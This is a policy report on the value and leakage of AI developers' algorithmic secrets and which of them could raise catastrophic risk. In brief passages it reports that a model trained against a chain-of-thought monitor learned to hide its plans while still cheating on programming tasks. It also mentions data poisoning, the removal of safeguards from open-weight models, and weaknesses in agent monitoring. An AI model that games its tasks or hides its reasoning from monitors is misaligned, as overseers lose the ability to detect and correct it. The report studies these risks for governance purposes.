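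Every case except the OpenAI intrusion came from an insider or a mistake. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, describes a common allegation in recent AI disputes, that an employee took material in the final days of a job, hid the copying and moved straight to a competitor. Their law firm, Fenwick, advises companies to watch staff who are selling shares, attending interviews or showing signs of resigning.

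That advice fits xAI's account of Li but would have done little to stop Ding, who made his first upload 19 months before he resigned. Counihan and colleagues also recommend giving employees access only to what their jobs require. This might have limited Ding's theft more, since he worked on GPU software but took detailed TPU specifications.

The public cases are probably a poor sample of all leaks. Suppose employees take secrets 20 times, ten times by copying files and ten times by relying on memory. If companies detect three of the copying cases and none of the others, then settle or stay silent about two of the three, the public will hear of only one case, and it will involve copied files. An observer might then underestimate both how often secrets leak and how often people take them by memory.

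The known cases may also involve less careful people than the undiscovered ones. Google found Ding's main uploads after he had pitched a company based on them at a public event. An intruder working for a government would have no reason to do that, and someone who passes on a secret in conversation leaves no log to search.

Companies decide which of the remaining cases become public. A lawsuit draws attention to weak security and risks revealing more of the secret, so they may prefer to settle, as Uber and Waymo did during their trial. OpenAI's staff knew about the 2023 intrusion for more than a year before two people told a newspaper.

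## Which kinds leak most easily, and which are worth most to a rival?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use four properties to describe how easily an algorithmic insight can leak:

- size, or how much information it contains, since one person can memorise a few lines of code but not a whole training system
- access, or how many people need it to do their jobs
- medium, or where it exists, such as in code, documents, slides or people's memories
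- observability, or how far outsiders can detect it from a product's behaviour, price or speed

Two more properties affect how much a rival would want the insight. Transferability is how easily it moves to other models, chips or tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable before someone else discovers it or something better replaces it.

### What RAND's experts worried about

RAND's researchers consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely in their own time. The experts judged which methods of theft would be feasible for attackers at five levels of ability. The lowest level is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 to spend, and the highest is a state operation with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion.

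The final list has 44 attack routes, 38 of which RAND had identified in an earlier study of how to protect model weights. The six new ones are exploiting former employees, drawing out information in conversation, spying on a building from outside, spying inside it, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets. Most of these are new because an insight, unlike a file of weights, can be small enough to overhear or glimpse.

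The experts rated human sources as the top concern. This category covers bribery, extortion, seduction and planting an agent among job candidates, but also staff who talk too freely at conferences and parties. The experts also thought even an amateur could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems or former employees. Such attacks succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes.

The known cases cannot confirm this ranking, because leaks in conversation rarely become public. Only one of the 20 panel members listed expertise in AI research, while three specialised in human intelligence attacks. The panel's views on how secrets escape therefore deserve more weight than its views on which techniques are valuable.

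Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. This was a judgment from discussion, since RAND did not score the value of individual insights. Their example is the transformer's attention mechanism, which was very valuable but could have leaked in an overheard phone call.

RAND also declined to rank types of insight or match each type to particular security measures, because one insight often exists in several forms, and a thief can attack each form differently. A rating of a whole category can therefore describe only its typical member.

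### Rating the seven kinds

The ratings in the table below are this report's own, not RAND's. They apply to a typical secret at a closed developer. A short shelf life is less than about a year, and a medium one is roughly one to three years.

| Kind of secret | Size | Access | Main medium | Observability | Transferability | Shelf life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Small | Wide | Ideas, code | Medium | High | Short |
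| Pretraining data | Small | Narrow | Documents, code | Low | High | Medium |
| Scaling and hyperparameters | Small | Narrow | Documents, skill | Low | Low for fitted numbers, high for general rules | Medium |
| Post-training and RL | Large | Wide | Code, documents | Medium | High | Short for methods, medium for tasks |
| Infrastructure | Large | Wide | Code, skill | Low | Low | Medium |
| Inference | Medium | Wide | Code | Medium | Medium | Short |
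| Failed experiments and internal tests | Large | Wide | Documents, memory | Low | Medium | Medium |

The important choice in a secret about architecture, data or scaling often fits in a sentence or a short table. It may be an attention variant, the examples used to train a filter, or a rule for setting the learning rate. RL task sets, training software and full experiment logs are much larger. Inference secrets fall in between, since one technique may take a page of code and a whole serving system takes much more.

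**Access.** Many engineers maintain training and serving systems, and nearly everyone who trains, tests or runs a model needs to know its structure. Contractors write many of the RL tasks. Researchers need to see each other's failures to avoid repeating them. Data mixtures and scaling fits can stay within the pretraining team. This column is the least certain, because developers don't publish who can open which files.

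The table lists the forms that carry the most useful detail. Code and documents matter most for RL because a rival would want the tasks and graders themselves. For infrastructure, a rival would also want the skill of engineers who have run large jobs. Much of what a company knows about its failures is still in its researchers' memories, although AI agents now write more of it down.

Researchers have recovered some details of closed architectures through paid access, and a model's speed offers further clues. Better inference shows up in prices and response times, but customers can't see how it was achieved. A model's answers don't reveal its post-training recipe, but rivals can train their own models on them. The other four kinds leave almost no trace in the finished product.

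Some kinds of secrets transfer to a rival more easily than others. Developers have repeatedly adopted each other's published architectures, a good data filter works on anyone's copy of the public web, and developers can use a set of RL tasks to train almost any model. Fitted scaling constants depend on the developer's own data, but a rule about which small-scale results to trust could help anyone. Infrastructure code depends on particular chips and internal systems. Scheduling software for inference transfers fairly easily, while a compressed cache requires a model trained to use it. Knowledge of failed experiments may not transfer, because an idea that failed on one model may succeed on a larger one.

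**Shelf life.** Competitors have published equivalents of many architecture, inference and RL methods within a year. Individual RL tasks stay useful until models master them. Rivals have to find good data mixtures, training settings and infrastructure fixes through their own experiments, which takes longer. But new chips and larger models make some of these findings obsolete, and they also reduce the value of records of failures.

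Architecture ideas probably leak most easily, because they are small, widely known inside the company and partly visible from outside. Post-training secrets come next, because contractors and customers both see part of the result. Choices about data and scaling are just as easy to pass on in conversation, but fewer people know them. Infrastructure is the hardest to transfer whole.

### How long secrets have lasted

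OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek showed an early version of R1 about ten weeks later, in November, and released R1 on 20 January 2025, just over four months after o1-preview. OpenAI had probably kept its method secret for longer than those four months before releasing o1-preview. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI was developing a reasoning method called Strawberry, previously called Q*, a name that had appeared in the press in November 2023. Releasing the product showed rivals that the method worked and was worth copying.

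R1 is a single, unusually quick case. Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models had open weights, while the frontier models were closed, so the figure also roughly shows how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The lag reflects chips, data and staff as well as secrets. A rival can also match a model's performance without learning its developer's methods, for example through distillation.

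Known examples probably make secrets look shorter-lived than they are, because outsiders can measure how long a secret lasted only if they know it existed. A learning-rate rule that one company has kept to itself for three years would be missing from those examples.

### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers often express the value of better algorithms as an amount of compute. RAND's figure of a roughly threefold gain each year comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected test results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard text benchmarks, then fitted a version of the Chinchilla scaling law in which each parameter and token counts for more every year. In the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months.

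That rate equals a gain of about 2.7 times a year. The 95% confidence interval, from 4.5 to 14.3 months, corresponds to gains of 1.8 to 6.3 times a year. The estimate covers only pretraining and cannot separate better algorithms from better data. New methods also tended to arrive with larger budgets, so their effects are hard to tell apart.

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a higher rate, about sixfold a year, with wide uncertainty. It uses benchmark results to place models on a single capability scale, so its estimate also includes gains from post-training. Sixfold is still within the range that Ho and colleagues considered plausible for pretraining alone.

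Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated a much higher rate for catching up, with the compute needed to match an earlier frontier model falling by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Followers can use published research, cleaner data and distillation to match earlier models, so the figure is a better guide to how fast they close a gap than to how fast the leaders make discoveries.

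### What a four-month lead is worth

A lead can be converted into compute with one formula:

value of the lead = yearly gain ^ (months ÷ 12)

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a four-month lead is worth 3^(4/12), or about 1.4 times the compute. A rival using algorithms from four months earlier would have to spend about $720 million to match a training run that costs the leader $500 million. The table also gives the value of a seven-month lead, the average gap that Epoch AI found.

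| Yearly gain | Four-month lead | Seven-month lead | Lead needed to be worth 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times (Ho and colleagues) | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 25 months |
| 6 times (Epoch AI) | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 15 months |
| 16 times (Scher, low) | 2.5 times | 5.0 times | 10 months |
| 60 times (Scher, high) | 3.9 times | 10.9 times | 7 months |

These values apply only if the rival obtains everything the leader has learned in those months and can use it. They also include techniques the leader has published, since none of the yearly rates separates public knowledge from secrets. If published research supplied half of the threefold yearly gain on a logarithmic scale, the secret part of a four-month lead would be worth about 1.2 times the compute.

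A single stolen technique would be worth less still, and the gains from several don't simply add up. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) changed one component of a small model at a time and measured the saving. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a combined improvement of 21.7 times over the LSTM, an older kind of model, but the actual improvement was 7.9 times. If a rival already has good methods, stolen techniques would probably overlap with them in the same way.

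### Why large developers gain more

Gundlach and colleagues also found that some methods save more compute in larger training runs. They compared modern transformers with LSTMs, which process text one token at a time. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss, which takes a larger run. Extrapolating to typical budgets for notable models in 2023, they estimated a 352-fold gain from switching to early transformers.

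They then added up all the gains they could account for between 2012 and 2023:

| | Estimated total gain |
|---|---|
| At small scale, including estimates from other studies | Less than 100 times |
| Extrapolated to 2023 budgets | About 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year |
| Ho and colleagues' trend, for comparison | About 22,000 times |

The largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is very long, and small errors in the fitted curves could change the total a lot. Ho and colleagues had warned that some gains might appear only at large scale, and that they had not directly observed a gain of 22,000 times anywhere in their data.

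The transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the extrapolated gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Google researchers published both, so the largest known improvements of that period were open to everyone. But the study is weak evidence about what closed developers now hold back, because they have published much less since 2023 and the study omits RL.

Epoch AI's researchers considered the same possibility in their capability model, which has the form

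capability = k × log(compute) + b

Their main estimate assumes that better algorithms raise b, which helps every model equally. If better algorithms raise k instead, large models gain more. Suppose k is 10 points per tenfold increase in compute and a new method raises it to 12. A model with 100 times some starting amount of compute would gain 4 points, and one with 10,000 times that amount would gain 8.

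*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which algorithms and compute each set a ceiling on capability, and the lower ceiling is the limit. A company already limited by compute would then gain nothing from stealing better algorithms until it bought more chips. The real relationship is probably less strict, since a better data filter helped even the small models in academic experiments. But if large gains depend on scale, a company with a small cluster may be unable to tell whether a stolen method works, because small trials might show little benefit.

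### Which rival would gain what

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the same point about other resources. A stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with enough compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out, though a group without these could still sell the recipe or use it to fix one weakness. Someone who steals weights can run the model at once, but a stolen method can improve every later model its new owner trains. In RAND's example, a company that had stolen RLHF before its publication would have gained no finished model, but it could have made each of its own models more useful.

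The most valuable kind of secret therefore depends on what the rival lacks. Nobody has measured this directly, so the pairings below are judgments.

| Rival | Most useful secrets | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer with a similar amount of compute | RL tasks, private tests, records of failed experiments | It already trains large models well and would gain most from skipping work |
| Rich company new to the field | Infrastructure, scaling rules | It can buy chips but lacks engineers who have run large training jobs |
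| Experienced company short of chips | Data filters, efficient architectures, infrastructure | It needs more results from each chip |
| Small team without a cluster | Post-training methods, product code | It can apply them to open-weight models at low cost |

RL tasks and graders are probably worth the most to rivals that already train strong models. The same tasks and graders work with many models, they are expensive to get right, and distillation is only a partial substitute for them. Developers pay a premium for exclusive RL environments, which is some evidence of this. No comparable market exists for data mixtures or scaling rules, so their value is harder to judge.

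Infrastructure could be worth more to a rich newcomer than any set of tasks, because a company that can't keep a large training run going can't use the other secrets well.

### Could secrets be worth 100 times the compute?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a much higher value in Situational Awareness, a series of essays from June 2024. He estimated that algorithmic secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times the compute to China, far more than the roughly threefold cost increase that he attributed to American chip export controls. His argument has four steps:

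1. Better algorithms improve the efficiency of compute by about half an order of magnitude a year, or 3.2 times. Techniques that get more out of a finished model add to this.
2. Leading American companies have stopped publishing their advances, so public research will fall behind.
3. If the companies can keep their secrets, they will be years ahead of Chinese developers.
4. The secrets will include new methods, such as RL and synthetic data, that developers will need once they run short of text for pretraining. More compute could not replace these.

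The yearly rate in the first step is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate, and the total is high because the lead is long. At 3.2 times a year, a tenfold advantage takes two years to build and a hundredfold advantage takes four, but Epoch AI measured an average gap of seven months. Scher's highest rate would make a seven-month lead worth more than 10 times the compute, but that rate includes the methods followers use to catch up, so it can't be used as evidence that followers are unable to catch up.

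*Security Forecast*, which Romeo Dean wrote in 2025 for the AI 2027 scenario project, also tries to quantify the effects of theft. RAND's researchers chose not to, and left companies to judge how sensitive each insight is. Their caution seems reasonable, because any estimate depends heavily on how long a rival would take to find the same method independently.

Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that advances leak quickly and that other researchers can reproduce them from little information. He therefore opposes government control of algorithmic ideas, except perhaps in a few very dangerous areas. His main example is DeepSeek's reproduction of o1. A broad idea that customers can see in a product may well spread that fast, but the example is less relevant to a data mixture or a set of training rules that leaves no visible trace.

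Events since 2024 don't fully settle the disagreement. Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within one to two years. Chinese developers have since stayed competitive, which Aschenbrenner would expect if the secrets leaked and Caputo would expect if the ideas were easy to rediscover. For reasoning models, there is more evidence for rediscovery than for a leak. DeepSeek had published its training method, GRPO, months before o1 appeared, and other groups later obtained strong results with RL alone.

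Aschenbrenner also thinks companies can protect their secrets. He estimated that thousands of people had access to the most important ones in 2024, but that only dozens at each company needed the key details of any given breakthrough. He compares AI developers to trading firms, which keep their secrets even though some employees could give away the firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation. The comparison is imperfect because a trading firm doesn't sell the public a product that competitors can train on.

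Strict security slows research, and Aschenbrenner uses a 10% slowdown as an illustration. At that rate, a developer would lose four months of progress in 40 months. DeepSeek took about four months to match o1, so security that strict wouldn't be worthwhile for a secret that rivals were about to find anyway. It would make more sense for secrets that last for years, but a company can't know in advance which secrets will last.

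## Which secrets would raise catastrophic risk if they spread?

A secret that saves a rival $100 million may do no harm to anyone else, while a cheap method with little commercial value could help someone cause a disaster. The disasters that worry researchers most include biological weapons, large cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. Unpublished know-how affects these risks in four ways:

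| Know-how | What changes if it spreads |
|---|---|
| General efficiency gains | More organisations can afford to train a dangerous model |
| Post-training and scaffolding methods | Small teams can strengthen models they have downloaded |
| Methods for automating AI research, or for learning after deployment | Progress speeds up, and tests done before release become less informative |
| Protective know-how | Attackers can evade some defences, but other developers can adopt better ones |

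### Efficiency gains and legal thresholds

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. More organisations can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and each organisation gets better performance from the same budget (the performance effect). The largest spenders therefore tend to reach a dangerous capability first, and others follow as costs fall. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

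This account initially assumes that everyone has the same methods. If one developer keeps an improvement secret, that developer gets the performance effect and nobody else gets the access effect. A leak gives outsiders the access effect sooner.

Cheaper training also weakens laws that rely on fixed amounts of compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. An American executive order used 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Suppose that a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP has a dangerous ability, and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year:

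| Years later | Compute needed for the same ability | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ FLOP | $16 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $5.4 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | $1.8 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | $0.6 million |

The costs assume $2 per chip-hour and the speed DeepSeek got from its chips when it trained V3. After three years, a developer could train an equally dangerous model with one twenty-seventh of the compute that triggers the presumption. This figure is uncertain, but the range Ho and colleagues gave for yearly progress puts it between 4 × 10²² and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold.

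The law lets the European Commission classify a model by its capabilities as well as its compute, and requires the Commission to keep its criteria up to date. But Caputo expects the compute threshold to matter more in practice than its wording suggests, because it is the only clear cut-off.

Only part of this fall in required compute depends on secrets. If public research supplied half of the yearly gain on a logarithmic scale, an outsider using only public methods would need about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years, and would take another three years to get down to 3.7 × 10²³. A complete leak would let the outsider reach that lower figure three years sooner.

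A small group has little reason to train its own model, even for $600,000, because open-weight models lag the frontier by only months and the group could download a better one. Efficiency secrets probably matter more if they reach companies and governments that already train large models. Each new developer near the frontier makes its own decisions about testing and safeguards, and if just one released its weights, everyone would have the capability.

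Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use the delay before others catch up to find software vulnerabilities with their best models, ahead of attackers with weaker models. They expect this to work less well where attack is much easier than defence, which may be true of biotechnology.

### Cheap methods that strengthen downloaded models

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out post-training and inference methods because they are cheap and fairly simple to use. A small team, or even one person, could apply them to a public model without paying for pretraining. One such method is scaffolding, software that gives a model tools and memory and organises its work into steps.

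Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared these methods by their compute-equivalent gain:

1. Measure the score of a model that was trained with compute C and uses the method.
2. Estimate the training compute, C′, that a model without the method would need to reach the same score.
3. Divide C′ by C.

For example, Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model that its developers taught to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20. The table gives this and four other results:

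| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on some tests | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking a model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Agent scaffolding (LATS) | More than 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a second model | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
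| Fine-tuning with human feedback (InstructGPT) | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the methods had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the compute for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so 1% would be about $500,000. Some methods cost less than 0.01%, or about $5,000.

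These gains are narrower than they look from the numbers. Extra pretraining tends to help with most tasks, but a model that improves at arithmetic by using a calculator does not improve at biology. The figure for InstructGPT is probably so large because extra pretraining does little to help a model follow instructions. Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' results and did not have high confidence in any single estimate.

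The evidence is also old. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that nearly all the methods in such studies date from 2022 and 2023. It cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training enhancements add a further threefold gain in efficiency each year. Combined with the threefold gain in pretraining, that would give a ninefold gain each year. After three years, the model in the threshold example would need only 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, less than a twentieth of what GPT-3 used. That is hard to believe for a model's general abilities, though it may be true of particular tasks.

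Developers may also be making outside scaffolding less important. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compares models that answer as ordinary chatbots with the same models in a plain coding-agent setup. The preview versions of DeepSeek V4 performed about the same in both, but the final versions, which had received much more training as coding agents, showed a clear gap between the two. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive. If the pattern holds, people who download a model already get much of the benefit of good scaffolding, and a leaked scaffold adds less danger than it would have in 2023. A leaked post-training recipe would matter more, but using it would take more compute.

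For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to make it as dangerous as they could. The training helped most in biology, but on average the model still performed worse than o3, OpenAI's closed reasoning model. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add some biological risk without significantly advancing what the best models could do.

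That result is only partly reassuring. OpenAI was testing its own product, and customers could use o3 only through a service that OpenAI could monitor. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since 2025. The researchers warned that even small open models might reach OpenAI's "High" risk level if progress continued.

Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Developers cannot recall a model after releasing it, so a new enhancement method could strengthen every suitable model already in circulation, including models that their developers judged safe before the method existed.

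How much a leaked post-training method could strengthen open models depends partly on whether post-training gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at things it can already do, a distinction drawn in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026). If post-training mostly improves reliability, pretraining largely limits how dangerous an open model can become. The researchers argue that the type of training does not determine which effect occurs, so a developer can't assume that RL creates new abilities or that supervised training does not.

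Developers can allow for later improvements when they decide whether to release a model. The Alignment Forum post *forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* argues that risk assessments should do this for models that are open or could be stolen. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, adding protections before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. Practice seems to lag behind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer only 25% on this point because the developer acknowledged the uncertainty but did not say how large a margin it allowed.

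### Methods that speed up AI research

A method for automating AI research could increase the risk from every other kind of secret, because its holder would find new techniques faster. An ordinary efficiency trick reduces the compute needed once, but the savings from faster research could grow each year. Suppose the method doubled the pace of progress, so that algorithms became nine times as efficient each year instead of three. After one year, the holder would need a third of the compute it would otherwise have needed, and after three years, one twenty-seventh.

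Developers made several claims in 2026 about how much AI already helps their research. Anthropic reported that its staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview, an early version of its restricted model. OpenAI said its researchers had used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) cites both claims, which are the companies' own accounts, as are their September announcements about automated research.

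A fourfold gain in productivity can speed up a project by less than four times. If half of the project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run, making the other half four times faster cuts the total time by 37.5%, so the project is only 1.6 times as fast.

The claims are good evidence that AI does a lot of the routine work at these companies, but it is still speculation that automated research will keep accelerating itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* names a "software only intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI without better chips, as a case where algorithmic secrets could be very important. It also lists the possibility that automated research will bring too little benefit to sustain progress. If experiments need a lot of compute, a thief with few chips would gain little from the method.

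Much of the ability to automate research also lies in a model's weights. The algorithmic secrets would be the RL tasks used to train the model to do research, the scaffolding that divides the work among agents, and the methods for checking their results. A rival would need a strong model to get much use from the scaffolding or the checking methods.

Learning after deployment is more speculative still. Most current models keep the same weights until the developer releases a new version. If a model kept learning from its work, tests done before release would no longer describe the current system. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that governments might then have to monitor the chips that run models as well as those that train them. Attackers could also try to influence what the model learned from its users. These are reasons for caution if such methods succeed, but nobody yet knows how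 dangerous their spread would be.

### Know-how that protects

Some defences work better if their details stay secret. Attackers can try to hide harmful behaviour in a model by placing malicious text where developers collect training data, which is called data poisoning. Experiments suggest that a few hundred documents can be enough, even as models and datasets grow. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends keeping the details of data filters confidential, because an attacker who knew them could write text that gets past them.

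They also point out two drawbacks of dividing the work so that few people know the whole filtering system. It slows the teams down and could make the filters worse. It also gives more power to the few researchers who do understand the whole system, which is a problem if one of them is the attacker.

Private safety tests, misuse detection systems, and decoys such as Anthropic's fake tool descriptions also work less well once their targets know about them.

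Other protective methods do more good when developers share them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material.

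*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that filtering pretraining data makes a model more than ten times as resistant to hostile training as protections added after pretraining do. The best methods for making a finished model forget dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile training.

O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied by a person or a search tool. Filtering should work less well for cyberattack skills than for specialised knowledge, because those skills overlap heavily with ordinary programming. The model they tested was also small, at 6.9 billion parameters, so a frontier model might reconstruct more of the missing knowledge from general science.

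Developers have to filter dangerous material out of their data before pretraining, so the method helps most if makers of open-weight models know it before they start. It gives a rival little commercial advantage. Developers can publish the general method and its results but withhold the list of removed documents, which could serve as a guide to dangerous material.

A second method worth sharing is to keep graders from scoring a model's chain of thought during RL. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI showed why in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). A monitor model that read the chain of thought could often catch a model cheating on programming tasks. When the researchers penalised that model for openly planning to cheat, it learned to hide its plans and often kept cheating. A developer that makes this mistake loses a way of noticing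 other problems, and customers who see only summaries of the reasoning cannot tell that it has happened.

### The case for restricting what spreads

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI, who wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development. Their case for protecting algorithmic secrets follows from that aim:

1. Governments can control AI development by controlling chips, because advanced training needs thousands of them and few companies make them.
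2. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips that a dangerous model needs, so governments have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters.
3. Knowledge that has already spread could make a long halt harder to enforce.
4. Governments and developers may therefore need to restrict publication of the riskiest methods and protect them from theft.

One suggestion is to study legal precedents such as the Invention Secrecy Act, which lets the US government keep some patent applications secret, and the rule that certain nuclear information is classified from the moment someone creates it.

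The argument is strongest for people who agree with Barnett and Scher that AI development is likely to end in catastrophe, possibly human extinction, unless governments change its course. Someone who considers this unlikely would give more weight to the research and medical benefits that restrictions might delay. But the argument's second step is also a problem for more modest policies, including the EU's threshold and American chip export controls.

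The argument is stronger for restricting a method that mainly improves one dangerous skill than for restricting a general efficiency gain, which helps hospitals and weapons programmes alike. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a technique for medical reasoning has very different effects from one that makes weapons easier to develop, but they take no position on whether general improvements should spread.

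### How well the objections hold up

One objection comes from computer security, where experts distrust "security by obscurity". *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces this view to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military communication system should stay secure even if the enemy steals its design. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design can help as one protection among several. Relying on it is risky because the flaws remain and fewer people look for them.

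This objection is a good reason not to depend on a secret data filter. A developer should assume that attackers will learn how the filter works, and should also test the finished model. But the objection does not apply to efficient training methods or to methods of strengthening open models, because the danger is that other people can use them, and public scrutiny would not remove that danger.

Even if ideas are hard to contain, as DeepSeek's four-month pursuit of o1 suggests, a secret that lasts only a few months can be worth keeping if someone uses the time. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) calls the period before a public release an "adaptation buffer", in which cybersecurity firms could use the new model to find and fix vulnerabilities. Four months is long enough to repair a lot of software, but not to develop and stockpile treatments for a new disease. The case for delay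 is stronger in cybersecurity than in biology, unless the secret can last for years.

A third objection is that secrecy hides risks from outsiders. According to AI Frontiers, companies use their most capable models internally for months before release, when the public and outside auditors may not know what the models can do. California law requires developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither this law nor the EU's code of practice specifies what information about internal models developers should disclose.

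David Rein of the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish general summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted reviewers under nondisclosure agreements. Reviewers mostly need to know what a model can do, how the company uses it and how its safeguards work, which doesn't require the full training recipe.

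Some safety questions concern the training recipe, such as whether graders scored the chain of thought. A developer can answer that question without revealing its tasks or settings. Using reviewers reduces the conflict between secrecy and oversight but does not remove it, because each additional reviewer could leak secrets.

The last objection is that secrecy concentrates power. If a few companies hold the best methods, their leaders could gain influence that nobody outside can check. Banerjee and Aarne warn that an executive might secretly train a model to serve their own interests, and that senior staff can often override security controls. Barnett and Scher also worry that authoritarian control could come from a government that wins a race to build advanced AI, or from the central control of chips that a long halt would need.

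Abuse of power by AI developers is a serious danger, but publishing their methods would do little to reduce it. Most people could not use a better pretraining method, because they don't have the chips, and the largest companies may gain the most from it. A leak would mainly help other large companies and governments. That would make a monopoly less likely, but it would also increase the number of organisations able to build a dangerous model. Independent auditors and controls that executives can't override would address the abuse of power more directly.
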